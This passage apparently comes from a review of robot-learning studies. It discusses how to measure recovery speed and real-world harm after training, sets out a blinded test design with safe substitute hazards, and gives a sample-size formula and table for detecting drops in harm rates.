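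The evidence for higher task success is good, at least for familiar tasks. Studies of recovery, such as Dream2Fix and LIBERO-Recover, measure how often robots recover, but none of the studies in the table appears to report how long recovery takes. A test of recovery speed would have to time each recovery from the moment of failure and include attempts in which the robot never recovered. Otherwise, a robot that handled only the easiest failures would look fastest.

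StressDream comes closest to measuring harm on a real robot after such training. In three of its six tasks, an attempt failed if any coffee beans or candy spilled, so part of the improvement may reflect fewer spills. But an attempt also failed if the robot never lifted the bag, and the success rates do not distinguish spills from failed lifts. A recount of the 60 attempts per policy on these tasks would show how many ended in a spill.

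Rahtz and colleagues measured unsafe behaviour, but only in simulation. Cao and Bansal counted prevented failures on a real robot arm, but the accident they tested was minor, a badly tipped tomato.

A convincing test of harm on a real robot would need:

- a list of harmful events, fixed in advance and scored separately from the task, such as water reaching a laptop or the gripper pressing on a hand with more than a set force
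- safe substitutes, such as a dummy hand with force sensors, a blunt knife and cold water
- the same scenes for the old and new policies, with judges who do not know which policy they are watching
- some types of hazard that the training data did not contain
- the number of completed tasks alongside the number of harmful events, so that a robot cannot do well by standing still

It would also need many attempts. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 threshold is:

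n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm before and after training, and n is the number of attempts for each policy. The last column assumes two minutes per attempt:

| Harm before | Harm after | Attempts per policy | Robot time for both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | 13 hours |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | 150 hours |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 | 1,570 hours |

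A test with 120 attempts per policy, as in StressDream, would often fail to detect even a drop in the rate of harm from 20% to 10%. Laboratories can keep the number of attempts manageable by staging scenes in which the original policy often causes harm.
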